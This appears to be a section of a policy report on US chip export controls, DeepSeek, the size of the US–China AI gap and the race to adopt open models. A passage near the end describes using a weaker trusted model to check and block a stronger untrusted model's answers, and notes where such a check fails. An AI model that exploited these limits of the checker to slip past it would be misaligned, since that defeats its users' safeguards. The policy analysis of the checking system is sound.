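Mallaby supported the controls in a long *Washington Post* essay in January 2023. DeepSeek's success two years later made him start to doubt them, and a trip to China in 2026 added to his doubts. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Mallaby (2026) put three objections to McGuire, who had spent almost three years on Biden's National Security Council and so was defending his own work.

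Mallaby first raised problems with enforcement, citing smuggling and the possibility that Chinese labs were also training on American clouds through front accounts. McGuire replied that they didn't need front accounts, because DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. Mallaby asked whether that negated the whole policy, and McGuire agreed that the loophole had become too large. He said there had once been an argument for allowing cloud access, because the United States could cut off a Chinese company that used American servers but couldn't recall a chip. Mallaby wondered how anyone would know which accounts to cut off.

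Mallaby also questioned the value of a small lead. He put China three to six months behind and thought that differences in how quickly companies adopt AI could easily outweigh that. Some people in Silicon Valley had backed the controls because they expected AI to start improving itself so fast that whoever got there first would win outright. Mallaby no longer believed the race would end so simply. McGuire said the administration had never relied on that theory and had wanted the largest lead possible. A lead of 18 to 24 months, he said, would be too big for faster adoption to make up.

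McGuire expects the US lead to grow because the compute used in the largest training runs has increased about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, the compute in a frontier run roughly doubles every six months. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls about fourfold a year, as estimates cited by SemiAnalysis suggest, it halves over the same period. A lab six months behind therefore needs only about a quarter of the leader's compute, and less if it distills the leader's models, which helps to explain how China has stayed close. But the compute needed to stay six months behind also grows 4.2-fold a year, and a country short of chips may eventually be unable to supply it. McGuire thought this could happen by 2027 or 2028 if the United States didn't sell China many more chips, and that date makes his prediction testable.

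Mallaby's last objection was that by treating China as the enemy in 2022, Washington had lost a chance to work with it on keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals. McGuire answered that Beijing would not have cooperated in good faith, and that managing the technology jointly would have been riskier than staying ahead. DeepSeek doesn't support either position, because the disagreement is about what the Chinese government would have done.

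They also meant different things by "failed." In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, Mallaby accepted that the controls slow China "a bit" and said he would not give them up unilaterally, though he would consider trading them for an agreement on AI safety. He judged the controls against the big American lead he had hoped for in 2023, while McGuire compared China's AI with what it would have been without them. Both could easily be right, and the evidence that China is short of compute is much stronger than the evidence that America has a large lead.

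DeepSeek's V4, released in late April 2026, provided evidence for both sides. In the Council on Foreign Relations article on the model, McGuire took it as a sign that the controls were working. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the Pro version to most customers, the kind of effect Segal had predicted when he said that chips matter for wide use. But McGuire also reported that American officials believed DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after Hopper. If so, the ban had failed to prevent training, the use it was most meant to stop. DeepSeek did not name the training chips in its report on V4.

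### The position in late 2026

The administration issued a rule on rented chips in November 2026, a year and a half after it had shelved Biden's attempt. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issues the chip rules, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. The rule came a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

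Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 have a combined TPP of almost three times the limit.

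Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally repeals most of the diffusion rule. BIS says the rule targets data centers in third countries, so it may not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

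If the rule cuts Chinese labs off from rented chips, Huawei can probably replace few of them. Even McGuire's generous case, a forecast made in 2025, gave Huawei only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. But Huawei's chips are becoming useful to DeepSeek. McGuire noted in the Council on Foreign Relations article that DeepSeek optimized V4 to run on them after training, reportedly at Beijing's direction. Weaker chips can handle answering users more easily than training, and DeepSeek had run short of capacity to serve customers in April.

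## Was this a "Sputnik moment", and how much did open models matter?

People arguing over chip controls assumed that the United States had a lead worth protecting, but in late January 2025 many Americans feared the country was losing it. On January 26, the day before the stock market fell, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*. Many others repeated the phrase that week.

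### The comparison with 1957

Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, an article on the website of Andreessen's firm, set out the history behind the Sputnik comparison. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched a 184-pound satellite that did little except beep. The launch frightened the federal government into an expensive crash program, and by 1969 Americans had landed on the moon. Calling DeepSeek a Sputnik moment therefore means claiming that a rival has pulled ahead and that the United States should respond with a great national effort.

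The Soviets reached orbit before the United States, whereas DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1, a model that OpenAI had already released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. DeepSeek was also a private company, while Sputnik was a government project.

The phrase "Sputnik moment" suited people who already wanted Washington to treat AI as a race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Andreessen had earlier called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. Malik (2025) thought the comparison revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*.

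Adam Segal was milder. When James Lindsay asked him on CFR's podcast whether this was a Sputnik moment or an exaggeration, he chose "a bit of an exaggeration". He said there was already a lot of talk of a race, a word he disliked, because of Stargate. He also mentioned a theory that DeepSeek had timed its announcement to deflate Stargate, but R1 came out on January 20, the day before Trump announced Stargate, so the dates don't fit.

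Segal's main objection was that people who talk about Sputnik or moonshots "think there is an end point", and he didn't expect AI to have one. Artificial general intelligence would come closest if whoever built it first could lock in the advantage, but Segal took DeepSeek as a reminder that they probably couldn't.

CFR's recap includes the quotation "Unlike Sputnik with the moon, AI doesn't have an endpoint." Segal made this point, but that sentence is not in the transcript.

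Segal expected the United States to stay at the cutting edge for "five to ten years". But he worried about flat funding for basic research, factories far from where innovation happens, and too few students in science and engineering. Americans set out to fix much the same problems after Sputnik in 1957, so although Segal rejected the comparison, he wanted some of the same response.

The US government did not respond to DeepSeek as it had to Sputnik. By June 2025, Segal and Sebastian Elbaum were warning in their Foreign Affairs essay that cuts to federal research funding could undermine American innovation. Most of the money for AI came from the private sector. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal put federal spending on nondefense AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. A year after R1's release,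 Siegler called the episode a Sputnik moment "that sputtered" in *DeepSought*, but acknowledged that it had been something of a wake-up call.

### A champion few in China expected

In Froman's round-up, Segal wrote that the Chinese were even more excited than the Americans. He quoted the state newspaper China Daily, which called a Chinese model surpassing ChatGPT "a historic moment". Technology executives praised DeepSeek as proof of Chinese creativity under American restrictions. But Segal added that nobody in China was saying the competition was over.

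On the podcast, Segal said part of the pride in DeepSeek came from its staff having trained in China, rather than being lured back from the United States or from Taiwanese firms. Chinese commentators had expected Huawei to be the national champion that would free the country from export controls. Segal also contrasted DeepSeek with China's big technology companies, which are known for "996" schedules (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week). By most reports, DeepSeek let people pursue side projects, and he thought this had helped them innovate.

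That makes DeepSeek rather poor evidence for Beijing's industrial planning. Segal thought Chinese scientists and entrepreneurs could clearly innovate, but not yet on the scale the state wanted.

### How large is the American lead?

Segal and Elbaum claimed in June 2025 that the gap between American and Chinese models was closing. They wrote that leading American models had beaten Chinese ones by double-digit percentage points at the end of 2023 and by single digits at the end of 2024, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had since "matched" American performance.

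"Matched" was a slight overstatement. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 141.8 on it, while OpenAI's o3, available since April, scored 146.8. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 eight months apart, and their scores differ by about 8 points.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Chris McGuire and Jessica Brandt both put the American lead at seven months in the Council on Foreign Relations article on the model. That matches Epoch AI's average since 2023, a period in which the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The average is a fair summary of those three years but gives little information about the lead in April. DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 was three to six months.

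Later figures vary a lot:

- Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared open-weight models with closed ones. The highest-scoring open models were Chinese, so their result is also a rough guide to the national gap.
- The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's model itself.
- Caixin Global (2026) reported the result from Stanford's annual AI Index.
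- Bloomberg Intelligence tracks the gap monthly, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) comes from a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the answer.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a warning about the future instead of a measurement.

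| Period or date of report | Estimated Chinese lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (open against closed) | Edwards and Emberson |
| April 2026 | 2.7% | Stanford AI Index |
| May 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May | Bloomberg Intelligence |
| October 2026 | About 3% | China Daily |
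| November 2026 | Could reach 9 months | Ahmed |

The percentages and the months measure different things. If one model answers 96 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 93, the gap is about 3%, although the second makes nearly twice as many mistakes. As both scores approach 100, the percentage gap shrinks, even if the weaker model stays the same number of months behind. The percentages also differ between sources. Bloomberg Intelligence's "record low" in June was more than double Stanford's figure from April.

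Months are easier to understand but awkward to calculate because labs release models at irregular intervals. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that one can count from the nearest frontier model above the lagging model, from the nearest below it, or from a smooth curve fitted to all the frontier models. For example, Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, a score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was therefore about eight and a half months behind counting from GPT-5, or five counting from Gemini. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 was also wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

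The date of a comparison matters just as much. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), so a comparison made then would have found the gap nearly closed. By mid-September, Kimi K3 was ninth, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released better models.

The evidence suggests that the United States still led in late 2026, probably by four to nine months, with no clear trend in the gap. This estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, so models the labs keep private could make the true gap larger.

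### Why being first may not last

Michael Horowitz thought DeepSeek's ability to build on open models and on the outputs of closed ones suggested that first-mover advantages "for this generation of AI models may be limited". Segal cited him on the podcast, saying that models would probably spread and that any first mover would have only a brief advantage.

Open weights speed this up because a company can adapt a capable model instead of paying to train one. It can also distill the model without the fake accounts that Anthropic complained about. DeepSeek's papers also gave rivals the method. Private weights make copying harder, but competitors can still train on a closed model's answers.

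Openness also limited DeepSeek's own advantage. McGuire wrote that by April 2026, Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 performed about as well as V4 on most public benchmarks and cost less to use than V4's Pro version.

The four-month gap Edwards and Emberson found is a rough measure of how long a closed model stays ahead of any model people can download. Epoch AI had found a three-month gap in October 2025, so the lead is short but doesn't seem to be disappearing.

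### Duffy's case for cheap AI

Kat Duffy questioned whether frontier AI was the right thing to compete over. In Froman's round-up, she wrote that American companies were focused on artificial general intelligence and ever larger models, while most countries wanted "functional AI as quickly as possible". Existing chips and open models could meet much of that demand.

She argued that the more the United States forced Chinese developers to work under tight constraints, the more it risked making China the world leader in cheap, energy-saving AI. Many governments and entrepreneurs would find this far more attractive than what she called the American "compute or bust" mindset.

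Her claim about demand is the stronger one. A hospital or tax office in a poor country has little use for a model that can do research mathematics if a much cheaper one can sort its records. Her claim about American pressure is weaker because scarcity explains only some of DeepSeek's efficiency, but the claim about demand doesn't depend on it. China could lead in cheap AI simply because its companies choose to compete on price and give their models away.

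Segal offered some support for Duffy's view. He had used Jeffrey Ding's argument that spreading a technology through an economy matters more than inventing it first. Segal used it mainly to defend the chip controls, but it supports Duffy's view equally well, because a free model that runs on older chips spreads more easily than an expensive closed one. Segal also noted that the Chinese had promised to make AI more accessible to developing countries, and that lower prices would help them do it.

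In January 2026, McGuire, Duffy and colleagues published *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a CFR collection. Duffy had moved on to governance by then, and her contribution doesn't discuss DeepSeek or cheap models. She suggested that China's state-centered system might be better suited than Europe's rights-based one to deploying AI agents on a large scale, which would give Beijing more influence over how other countries use them.

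### The case for the frontier

Cheap models still need chips to run on. A later Foreign Affairs article estimated that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, which lets the Americans serve far more customers and train bigger models. Brookings compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

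McGuire argued that V4's low price was irrelevant if DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve the model to many customers.

DeepSeek's shortage would be decisive for a closed model, but anyone with enough hardware can run V4, so the shortage limits DeepSeek's own sales more than the spread of its model. Hardware is still a real obstacle. Even at four bits each, the Pro version's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 800 gigabytes, the combined memory of ten H100s, so most users would have to rent hardware. Segal and Elbaum put the global cloud market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over 60% combined and Alibaba's at 4%, so American companies may end up earning money from Chinese models.

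A more serious problem for Duffy is that "good enough" models may not remain good enough. McGuire thought American labs might be pulling away in 2026 because they were using AI to develop the next generation of AI. Segal wrote in *The AI Balance of Power* that if models can rapidly improve themselves but still need enormous compute, smaller AI powers will never catch up with the United States and China. If models improve that quickly, a lead of a few months could be very valuable, and Horowitz's remark about "this generation" of models might not apply to the next.

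### The adoption race

By April 2026 Horowitz was making an argument close to Duffy's. In the Council on Foreign Relations article he called V4's distance from the frontier "the wrong question" and asked who was winning "the adoption race". V4 was open and at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. He thought second-best models like it could be enormously valuable, especially in the Global South, where countries were choosing among tools they could afford.

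He pointed out that Chinese models had more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 were also Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

A ranking by downloads leaves out America's best models, such as Claude and GPT-5.5, because nobody can download them. A download also doesn't show that anyone used the model. OpenRouter counts use, but its customers are developers who like to compare models and prices, and it misses everyone who goes directly to ChatGPT. The figures show that Chinese companies lead in open models and among price-conscious developers, but not that China leads in adoption overall. Horowitz himself said the United States was still ahead.

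Segal was more cautious about openness in the January 2026 collection. He wrote that the spread of AI might matter more than invention in 2026 but was harder to measure. Individual companies would make most decisions about which models to use, and would also consider whether a model fitted their systems for payment, security and data privacy. Many governments, especially in Europe, wanted AI of their own.

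### A plan for finishing second

In their June 2025 essay, Segal and Elbaum wanted to avoid a repeat of the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which the United States struggled to offer affordable products while China charged ahead. They made four main proposals:

1. **Broader evaluations.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, should promote tests that cover transparency, accountability, running costs and how easily users can modify a model, as well as raw ability.
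2. **Easy switching.** American companies should make it cheaper to move to their models, and Washington should push for international standards for the interfaces through which software communicates with a model. Developers should also put a layer of software between their applications and the model, so that they can replace the model without rebuilding everything.
3. **Checks on untrusted models.** Where a Chinese model is more capable but less trustworthy, a second system should compare its answers with those of a weaker trusted model, then warn users or block bad answers. This costs money and slows responses, so it should go first to uses such as medical diagnosis, fraud detection and traffic control.
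4. **Rules for sharing data.** Washington should avoid blanket bans. If a Chinese system diagnosed illness far more accurately than any American one, American hospitals should use it, with safeguards such as removing names or adding statistical noise that hides individual patients.

The first proposal could easily backfire. Segal and Elbaum hoped that broader tests would help sell American models, but tests that reward low cost and modifiable weights would favor DeepSeek and Qwen over closed American models. The government would also have trouble acting as a neutral judge. When CAISI, part of NIST, published its result in May 2026, one commenter in the forum discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* noted that skeptics could dismiss it as American models winning on tests only the American government could run.

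Easy switching has a similar drawback, since an interface that lets customers return to American models also lets them leave. Segal and Elbaum presented easy switching as a hedge, and it makes more sense as protection for users than as a way to win the market.

The checking system is the most original idea and the hardest to build. It should work where an answer is easier to check than to produce. In medical diagnosis, a weaker model may be unable to distinguish a stronger model's mistake from a correct finding that the weaker model missed. If the system blocks every answer the models disagree on, the hospital loses the extra accuracy that was the reason for using the Chinese model.
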